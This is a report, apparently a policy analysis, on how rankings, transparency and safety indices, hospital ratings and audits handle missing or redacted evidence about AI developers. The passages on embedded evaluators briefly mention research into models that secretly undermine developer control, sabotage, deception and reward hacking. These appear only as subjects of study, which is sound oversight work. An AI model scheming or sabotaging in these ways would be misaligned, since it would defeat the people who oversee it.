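Every overall score in this section also depends on the weights. The OECD calls all weights value judgments, including equal ones. When variables fall into groups, weighting each variable equally gives more weight to the larger group. A compiler who added three more capability columns to the invented table would reduce the weight of harm from a half to a third, perhaps without noticing. It is safer to set a weight for each kind of metric first and then divide it among that kind's columns.

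A geometric average, which for two scores is the square root of their product, makes it harder for a high capability score to offset a low harm score. A system that scores 100 for capability and 40 for harm gets 63, and one that scores 70 on both gets 70, while an ordinary average gives both systems 70. A geometric average still lets strengths offset weaknesses to some extent. Where they should not, the OECD recommends other methods, such as counting the indicators on which one unit does better than another, though a minimum standard is simpler for a buyer.

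A geometric average doesn't work with blanks scored as zero. One zero makes a system's whole average zero, so A, C and D would all tie for last.

### How far these choices can change a ranking

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much such choices affected a real benchmark that had used 18 data sets to compare 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival. They reanalyzed it with all 288 combinations of nine selections of data sets, two performance measures, four treatments of missing values and four ways of combining results.

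Almost any method could get almost any rank. Twelve of the 13 came first or second in at least one combination. The exception, a simple baseline that uses no information about the individual patient, ranked third at best. Nießl and colleagues then picked the most favorable option for each method, one choice at a time. Eleven methods ended up within one place of their best possible rank, and most needed no more than two changes. Somebody who tries a few reasonable analyses and keeps the most pleasing one can therefore report a badly misleading result without intending to cheat.

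How missing values were treated mattered less than the choice of data sets or performance measure. This result is reassuring only for benchmarks like this one, where values were missing because software failed on some runs. In the invented table, one system lacks every result of one kind, and the treatment of those gaps determines whether it ranks first or last. Many of the 13 methods also performed almost equally well, so small changes could move them several places. Ranks would be steadier among systems whose performance differed more.

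Nießl and colleagues recommend fixing the analysis in advance where possible and reporting the results of alternative analyses. They also discuss hiding the methods' names until the analysis is complete. Someone compiling AI results could do the same by having a colleague replace developers' names with letters before anyone chooses how to handle the missing results.

### What to publish beside a ranking

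A ranking should come with an explanation of how missing results were treated, the ranks under at least one other treatment, and the percentage of results available for each kind of metric. Capability and harm need separate percentages because an overall figure can hide gaps in the harm results. The invented table is 79 percent complete overall, but that figure combines 100 percent for capability with 58 percent for harm.

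The second treatment should differ from the first in what it assumes about missing results. A compiler who checked the shared-metrics ranking against the average of published results would find C first both times and might call the result robust, but neither treatment penalizes C for its missing results. It is more useful to compare the ranking when blanks are filled with metric averages to the ranking when they count as zero. The OECD also recommends showing the range of ranks each unit could have, which the compiler can work out from the bounds.

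| System | Capability results | Harm results | Rank with metric averages | Rank with zeros | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 | 2–4 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 1–3 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 | 4 | 1–4 |
| D | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 | 2 | 1–4 |

The compiler should also publish the full reporting table so that readers can apply their own weights and assumptions. If there is room for only one sentence beside the ranking, the compiler should use it to state which missing results would change the winner, for example, "C ranks first only if its three unpublished harm scores average more than 82.7."

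## How published indices treat undisclosed information

Organizations that publish indices of AI developers also have to decide how to score undisclosed information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, gives no point for information a company keeps to itself. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index leaves the decision to a panel of graders. In medicine, the US government does not give a hospital a star rating when too many of its results are missing.

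### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The latest edition, from December 2025, has 100 questions: 34 about the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and the policies that govern it. Each yes earns one point. The table gives the totals from Wan and colleagues and the points for the five questions about risk.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Risk questions (of 5) | Who prepared the report |
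|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 1 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Researchers |
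| xAI | 14 | 0 | Researchers |

A company earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not the result is good. IBM earned one for a risk evaluation in which its model scored 0.81 out of 1 on leaks of personal information, and a score of 0.20 would have earned the same point. The total is also a poor guide to how much a company discloses about harm, because an organization chart counts as much as a risk evaluation. OpenAI has less than half of Writer's total but more points on risk.

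Two of the questions help show whether developers report harm less often than capability. Twelve of the 13 companies published a capability evaluation when they released their model, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published a risk evaluation. The odds ratio is 27, compared with about 9 in the corrected AI Index tables, though one company's answer can change this figure considerably. A poor choice of benchmarks can't explain the gap, because any evaluation counts. Timing may explain some of it, because late results, such as those in Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, don't count. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help companies sell their products, whereas risk results could expose them to lawsuits.

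A company can sometimes earn a point without giving the information. For example, if it doesn't know how much energy its training used, it gets the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that does know. A company whose contract forbids disclosure usually gets the point too, if it explains the obligation. But Anthropic got no points on the 27 questions where it stated that the information was proprietary. Google acknowledged on 30 questions that it did not disclose the information, and Amazon did so on 33. A reporting table is more useful if it records such statements, because they help to distinguish information a company is withholding from information it doesn't have.

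#### Who prepares the report

The seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Part of the gap comes from the method, because a company can use its report to publish facts that no outsider could have found. The companies that declined to write a report may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this with six questions about information that is public by nature, such as terms of use. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The second group seems less open, but the difference is much smaller than on the full index.

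The researchers did not treat all companies that declined to take part the same way. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13. xAI, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia all declined. The researchers compiled reports for xAI and five other companies because of those companies' importance, so xAI has a score of 14, while Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia have no score. A reader who sees only the ranking would think worse of xAI than of Microsoft, although both declined.

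#### Why the average fell

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Over the same period, the researchers changed how they collected the information:

| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that prepared their own report | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 0 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 |

The average score was highest when every company wrote its own report and lowest when none did. In 2024, companies used the reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, which accounts for much of that year's rise. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary on the index's website, 74 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30 percent agreed in 2025.

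The set of companies also changed. The four added in 2025 (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies in both editions fell by five to six points on average, so about two thirds of the 17-point drop comes from the change in companies covered. The researchers took over writing the reports for two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral. The other seven, which wrote their own reports in both years, fell by less than two points on average.

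Even that small change is hard to interpret because only nine questions stayed the same. Of the others, 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones, many of which became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore lose points.

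The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing what the same company disclosed about the same subject in 2024 and 2025. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Some companies have become less open about some subjects, but the fall from 58 to 41 is much larger than the change among companies that took part in the same way both times.

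### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge how responsibly companies behave. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then reviewed the evidence and assigned letter grades, which range from F (0 points) to A (4.0 points).

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
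|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
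| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The index has no fixed rule for missing evidence. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. Suppose two experts grade a company that has published no risk assessment. One treats this as a failure and gives an F, while the other gives a C based on the remaining evidence. The average is a D. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't recalculate the ranking with a different rule for missing evidence, although they can do this for the Transparency Index.

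The five companies that answered the institute's survey take the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Answering could have raised a company's grade by giving experts evidence that the other companies kept private, and it is also one of the 37 indicators. Companies with good practices may also be more willing to answer questions about them. Z.ai, the lowest-ranked company that answered, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, the highest-ranked company that did not.

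The institute acknowledges that, because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. It says it chose indicators that have meaningful evidence and could show differences between companies. For example, companies rarely reveal what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so instead of grading that spending, the index covers how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their systems. This is a milder form of the shared-metrics rule, since the index keeps indicators on which several companies have nothing to show but leaves out subjects on which nearly all of them disclose nothing.

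#### How much of the grade reflects safety

The "Current harms" area comes closest to measuring what happens when people use the systems. Four of its nine indicators are outside benchmarks or sets of benchmarks, so a company can't hide poor results on them by withholding its own tests. Z.ai and Alibaba both get a C- here, ahead of Meta's D-. For risk assessment, which depends heavily on what a company discloses about its own testing, Meta gets a D+ and the two Chinese companies get an F. The Chinese companies' low overall grades therefore partly reflect missing evidence about process. But Meta's D- for current harms may not mean that its models did worse on the benchmarks, because that area also covers privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military work.

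The institute calls benchmark performance a minimum and says this area probably understates the extent of harm. The area leaves out or barely covers environmental harm, effects on education and users' loss of independent judgment. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which measures neither safety nor disclosure.

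Eight companies appear in both indices, which rank them in a similar order. The rank correlation between the transparency totals and the safety grades is 0.79 for the overall grades and 0.91 for the grades on current harms alone. This is some evidence that more open companies also do better on safety. However, eight companies are very few, the indices assessed different models, and experts who have just read a company's thorough reports may grade it more generously on everything. A company can also disclose little and still do fairly well on harm, as Alibaba did with a C- for current harms.

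### Why xAI scores 14 and 80

xAI shares last place on the Transparency Index but, as noted earlier, scores about 80 percent on the AI Transparency Atlas from Mamirov and colleagues. The obvious explanation is that the Atlas gives 45 percent of its weight to safety evaluation and critical risk, the main subjects of xAI's recent cards. To test this, one can apply the Atlas's weights to the Transparency Index's findings, matching each section to the closest group of questions. xAI had no points on risk, training data, basic facts about the model or measures to reduce its risks. It had 60 percent on rules for acceptable use and 11 percent on computing. With the Atlas's weights, it would score about 7 percent, or 13 percent with full marks for inputs and outputs, which have no close match. So the weights alone would have lowered xAI's score.

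Much of the difference must come from the newer Grok 4.1 card, which only the Atlas covered. The card's tests of biology, hacking, manipulation, refusals, sycophancy and lying correspond to items worth 21 of the Atlas's 100 points.

The two indices also have different standards. Training data is worth 15 points on the Atlas, so a company that disclosed nothing about it could reach 80 percent only by earning nearly every other point. The language models that scored the Atlas therefore probably gave points for descriptions of data that would have earned nothing on the Transparency Index, which requires details such as the five largest sources. Meta also scores about 80 percent on the Atlas but 31 points on the Transparency Index, so xAI isn't the only company to benefit from the Atlas's scoring.

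The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F, but this grade measures something different from the other scores. The institute says in its recommendations that xAI's tests of dangerous skills have serious gaps and that no procedure links a worrying result to a decision about release. A company can publish a detailed card, as the Atlas found, and still have practices that experts consider inadequate. Anyone who quotes these scores should name the model, the date and what was measured, because a claim like "xAI scores 80 percent for transparency" is misleading without them.

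### Hospital star ratings

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US Medicare insurance program, rates hospitals from one to five stars. It groups its measures into mortality, safety of care, readmission, patient experience, and timely and effective care. According to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a hospital gets a rating only if it has at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety. A hospital without enough data on either deaths or avoidable harm therefore gets no rating, however well it does on patient experience and waiting times.

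In the 2026 ratings, 3,203 hospitals qualified for a rating and 1,366 (30 percent) did not. Most of those that did not qualify are small. About 97 percent of hospitals with at least 100 beds have a rating, compared with half of smaller hospitals.

Once a hospital qualifies, CMS is lenient about its remaining missing scores. If a whole group is missing, CMS shifts its weight to the other groups, as an infographic from the software company Medisolv explains. This is the same as averaging the published results, which would reward AI developers for withholding scores. It is safer for hospitals because they generally can't choose what CMS measures. A score is usually missing because the hospital treated too few patients for a reliable figure, which reflects its size more than the quality of its care. CMS also compares each hospital only with others that have the same number of complete groups.

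#### The limit on stars for unsafe hospitals

Before the 2026 ratings, a hospital could get five stars despite very poor safety results if it did well on everything else. CMS (2025) announced in November 2025 that hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety would get at most four stars in the 2026 ratings. This cap applies only to hospitals with results for at least three safety measures.

This limit lowered the rating of only 15 hospitals, because few with such poor safety results would have earned five stars anyway. Under the same rule, CMS will replace it from 2027 with a one-star deduction for every hospital in the lowest quarter for safety. Hospitals with only one star are exempt, according to TechTarget. CMS estimated from 2024 data that the limit would have affected 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the deduction 459, according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps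 for 2026*. The deduction affects more hospitals because it makes safety count throughout the scale, not only for hospitals that would otherwise earn five stars.

Neither the limit nor the deduction can apply to the 844 of 3,203 rated hospitals (26 percent) that have fewer than three safety measures, however unsafe they may be. These hospitals can still be rated because they can qualify through mortality instead of safety. That is tolerable when hospitals can't decide which results to withhold, but it would not be in an index of AI systems, because AI developers can decide this.

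### An AI index with a similar rule

An AI index could rate a system only if it has results on both capability and harm. For example, it might require three results of each kind, including one on refusal of harmful requests, just as CMS requires results on mortality or safety. An index for employers that screen job applications could require results on bias instead. Results from outside testers would count, so developers could not keep a system out of the index by withholding their own.

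Several parts of the hospital rule would need to change:

| Hospital rule | Problem for AI | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality or safety must be present | A developer could choose the one on which it does better | Name one or more harm results that every system must have |
| Missing groups pass their weight to the others | A developer gains by withholding a poor result | Fix the weight of harm in advance |
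| The lowest quarter for safety loses a star | With seven systems, somebody always loses a star, even if all are safe | Set a minimum score that all or none could meet |
| The penalty needs three safety measures | A blank avoids the penalty | Give no top rating to a system with a required result missing |

The main drawback is that few systems would qualify at first. Of the seven models in the latest AI Index tables, only Claude Opus 4.5 has at least three of the listed results each for capability and harm. Grok 4.1 has three harm results but no capability results. If one harm result were enough, GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large would also qualify, bringing the total to three of seven. By comparison, 70 percent of hospitals have a rating. Buyers can't compare models using an index that rates only one, and readers would probably turn to a ranking that includes the well-known models.

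The index's publisher could solve much of this by testing the systems itself. At the earlier estimate of $100 per test per system, three refusal tests on seven systems would cost about $2,100, plus scoring. The index could begin with cheap tests like these and require tests of agents later. CMS's experience suggests that adding a widely available measure can help. A new measure of hospital-wide deaths allowed 89 more hospitals to qualify for a rating in 2026.

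Without such tests, a developer with poor results might prefer no rating to a low one. The index should therefore list unrated systems beside the rated ones and give the reason, such as "no published result for refusal of harmful requests". Capability scores can appear in a separate table so that buyers can still see them. Small developers would need free or subsidized tests. Otherwise the rule would exclude many of them, as it does small hospitals, and their exclusion would not show that their systems are less safe.

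## How auditors treat missing evidence

An auditor checks someone else's claims and states a conclusion for people who will never see most of the evidence. Financial auditors have to change that conclusion if important evidence is missing. New York City's rules for audits of hiring tools instead require a note about the missing evidence and leave the result unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies, under agreements that determine what the evaluators can say about missing evidence.

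### The rule in financial auditing

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether these contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to affect readers' decisions. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, covers cases in which the auditor can't give a clean opinion. Either the auditor has found that the statements are wrong, or the auditor can't get enough evidence to tell. The type of opinion then depends on how far the problem spreads:

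| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The statements are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the financial statements "except for" a named problem, and in an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and can claim only to have been "engaged to audit" the statements, not to have audited them.

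A problem is pervasive if it isn't confined to specific items, if it could affect a substantial proportion of the statements, or if it concerns disclosures fundamental to readers' understanding. The standard gives no percentage, so auditors have to use their judgment. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, kept the same definition in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026).

Auditors call an inability to obtain evidence a scope limitation. The cause may be outside the company's control, as when the authorities seize its records, or it may be timing, as when the company appoints the auditor too late to watch the annual stock count. Managers can also impose the limitation, for example by keeping the auditor away from the count. If the missing evidence is important enough, the auditor must qualify or disclaim the opinion whatever the cause. A limitation imposed by managers may also make the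 auditor more suspicious of fraud, but the auditor doesn't have to prove a bad motive before changing the opinion. The same rule would suit AI comparisons well, because a compiler often can't find out why a developer hasn't published a result.

When managers limit the evidence, the auditor must ask them to remove the limit. If they refuse, the auditor generally tells the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If another procedure provides enough evidence, there is no scope limitation. Otherwise the auditor qualifies the opinion or, if the gap could be pervasive, withdraws from the audit or disclaims an opinion. The auditor must explain in the report why the evidence was unavailable, and can't soften a qualified opinion with a phrase such as "subject to", which is not clear or forceful enough under the standard.

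### Applying the rule to AI developers

Systems C and D in the earlier invented table show how this could work for AI. D's developer published every result except the refusal result, and C's developer published three capability results but none on harm. Suppose an auditor must decide whether each system's overall score, with all six metrics weighted equally, is at least 80.

D's five published scores add up to 422, so it needs a refusal score of at least 58 to average 80. A lower score is possible, which makes the gap material. Because the gap affects only one of the six metrics, the auditor would probably give a qualified opinion, such as "Except for the possible effects of the unpublished refusal result, System D meets the standard."

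System C's three published scores add up to 273, so its missing scores would have to average at least 69. Those missing scores carry half of the total weight and include everything about harm. The auditor would disclaim an opinion on C, stating that its developer provided no evidence on harm.

Before reaching either conclusion, the auditor would ask the developer for the results, raise the matter with the developer's board if the developer declined, and consider testing the system directly. An outside refusal test could cost as little as $100, and a good one would remove D's scope limitation. C would also need privacy and truthfulness tests.

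The intended use can change the type of opinion. For a company building a chatbot for teenagers, refusal of harmful requests may be so important that the auditor should disclaim an opinion on D as well. ISA 705 includes a sample report in which the auditor disclaims an opinion because of a single item in the accounts.

C's developer might ask the auditor to confirm at least that the system is good at mathematics. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the statements as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one item in the same report, because this would contradict the disclaimer. However, the auditor can give a clean opinion on the company's financial position and disclaim only on its results for the year. The equivalent for AI would be a clean conclusion on capability and a disclaimer on harm, with no overall verdict. Ranking systems only on shared metrics and calling the top one the best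 is closer to what the standard forbids.

The rule would be harder to apply to AI than to accounts. Accounting rules specify what financial statements must contain, so an auditor knows when something is missing. No such rules specify which results about harms an AI developer must provide, so an auditor would have to agree on a list before starting. A disclaimer can make it hard for a company to borrow money or keep its shares listed, which gives managers a strong reason to hand over the evidence. An AI developer would have less to fear from a disclaimer unless its customers or regulators insisted on a clean opinion.

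### Audits of hiring tools

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. Unlike the disclosure laws for frontier models, the city's rules specify exactly what to calculate. The main figure is the impact ratio:

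impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 25 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, CIO Dive explains, the auditor uses each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*, a law firm's summary, notes that auditors must calculate ratios for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

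#### People whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. After public comments on an earlier draft, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) added a requirement to publish how many people are left out. Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144* quotes the city's sample note that the tool assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race and that the calculations exclude them.

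In an invented example, a tool assesses 10,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Women | 3,000 | 690 | 23% | 0.92 |
| Sex unknown | 3,000 | 300 | 10% | Not calculated |

The tool may treat women and men less equally than the published ratio of 0.92 suggests. Suppose the last row contains 2,000 women, of whom the tool selected 140, and 1,000 men, of whom it selected 160. The tool then selected 830 of 5,000 women (16.6 percent) and 1,160 of 5,000 men (23.2 percent), so the true ratio is 0.72, below the 0.8 rule of thumb.

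The summary has to give the number of people in the last row, but not their selection rate. A reader who knows only that 3,000 people are missing can't rule out a ratio of 0.34, which would result if they were 1,500 men the tool selected and 1,500 women it rejected. The disparity could also favor women. Readers can tell from the note that the ratio could be wrong, but the ratio stays at 0.92.

#### Groups under 2 percent of the data

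An auditor may also leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Suppose 150 of the 10,000 applicants are Native American and the tool selected 9 of them, or 6 percent. If it selected 25 percent of the racial group with the highest selection rate, the ratio for Native American applicants would be 0.24. The auditor can omit this ratio, and the lowest ratio in the summary might then be 0.9.

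In this case, readers can calculate the missing ratio themselves. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* explains that the auditor must justify excluding a group and still report the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. Dividing 6 by 25 gives a ratio of 0.24, although many readers will look only at the published ratios.

The exclusion exists because ratios for small groups are unreliable. The city's own sample tables include groups as small as four people, and JD Supra advises caution with such figures. If a tool gives each applicant a 25 percent chance of selection, it will reject all four members of such a group about 32 percent of the time (0.75 to the power of 4). In the group of 150, the same tool would select about 38 people on average, and chance would almost never reduce that to 9. The 2 percent threshold can't distinguish these cases because it depends on the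 group's share of the data, not its size, so an employer with a million applicants could exclude a group of 19,000 people.

#### Employers that publish nothing

Most of the evidence seems to be missing because employers publish no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers after the city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. An employer that publishes no audit may have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

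Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most tools treat groups fairly equally, or that employers with poor results decided the law didn't apply to them and didn't publish their audits. Researchers who study clinical trials have the same difficulty when a paper leaves out a side effect.

Enforcement had not solved the problem two years later. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's department had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, so an employer could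 benefit from staying silent. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators see the information and share evidence and conclusions with the public. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees received access and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal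 AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar program on November 16, 2026, with four organizations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI can ask the assessors to delay publication.

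The terms differ even within OpenAI's program. The table shows the terms for METR's work at Anthropic and for two of OpenAI's assessors, Transluce and Apollo. The Transluce column comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the Apollo column comes from statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
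|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information, in METR's November report | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto over conclusions | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
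| What the evaluator can tell readers | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

#### Redacted evidence

METR's first large report on Anthropic after the October announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what these terms mean in practice. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which matters because faster progress could leave less time to make models safe. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

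METR says at the start of its report that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check whether the full evidence supports the conclusions.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about these redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic would not provide the full report because the redacted information could help other developers move faster. White acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

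The amount of redaction varies. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions, marked each with a footnote, and judged that publishing the redacted passages would not have improved the public's understanding of the risk much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. A standard statement like this is useful in a comparison because it covers all four companies in the same way, including those with nothing important to redact.

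Evaluators with access to private material can also reveal that a company's public account left something out, making it more reassuring than the private one. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

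#### Evidence the evaluator never sees

A redaction hides evidence that the evaluator has already taken into account, but an evaluator who is refused access may have no basis for a conclusion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to others and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

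By early December, Apollo was already in a dispute with OpenAI over its access. It had planned to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control, that demanding tests did not provoke such behavior, that it had not occurred when OpenAI used the models internally, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a finding.

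If Apollo's description is right, an auditor following ISA 705 would treat this as a limit that managers imposed after agreeing to the work. The auditor would ask OpenAI to lift it and then go to the board. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI similarly lets Transluce take disputes to company executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI kept the limit, Apollo could give an opinion on the part of training it had examined but would have to disclaim an opinion on the other claims. Apollo's agreement allows for this, since its two reports will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

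### Does missing evidence change the conclusion?

The three kinds of audit give different answers:

| Audit | What is missing | What readers are told | Does the stated conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Important evidence on one item | The gap and the reason for it | Yes, usually to a qualified opinion |
| Financial statements | Evidence that could affect the whole | The gap and the reason for it | Yes, to a disclaimer |
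| Hiring tool | The sex or race of some applicants | The number of people | No |
| Hiring tool | Ratios for a group under 2 percent of the data | The group's size and selection rate, and the justification | No |
| Frontier developer | Evidence that the company redacted | That it redacted something, if the evaluator chooses to say so | Usually not |
| Frontier developer | Evidence that the evaluator never saw | What the evaluator couldn't assess | The evaluator decides |

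An evaluator who has seen the evidence can reasonably leave a conclusion unchanged when that evidence is redacted. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, but readers can trust them partly because they need a license, follow a common standard and can face inspections and lawsuits. Evaluators of AI companies don't yet work under a similar system, so their readers have more need to see the evidence.

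The last row is the weakest. Evaluators have the right to explain how missing evidence affected their conclusions, but no common rule tells them when to qualify or withhold a conclusion. They also depend on the company for further access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one source of pressure. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access, and the two plan a broader assessment in 2027. An evaluator in this position may hesitate to publish a disclaimer. A binding rule would make publishing one easier because the evaluator would have no choice.

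People who compile comparisons can adopt the auditors' rule without waiting for a law. If a system's only gap is a less important one, they could rank it with an "except for" statement. If it lacks an essential harm result or a whole kind of evidence, they could decline to rank it, as the index modeled on hospital ratings does. Unlike a note under the table, this changes what readers see first.

### Levels of assurance

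An accountant's conclusion can also depend on how thoroughly they checked the accounts. Accountants offer two levels of assurance. An audit gives reasonable assurance, and the auditor states that the accounts are fair. A review involves less work and gives limited assurance, so the accountant says only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong.

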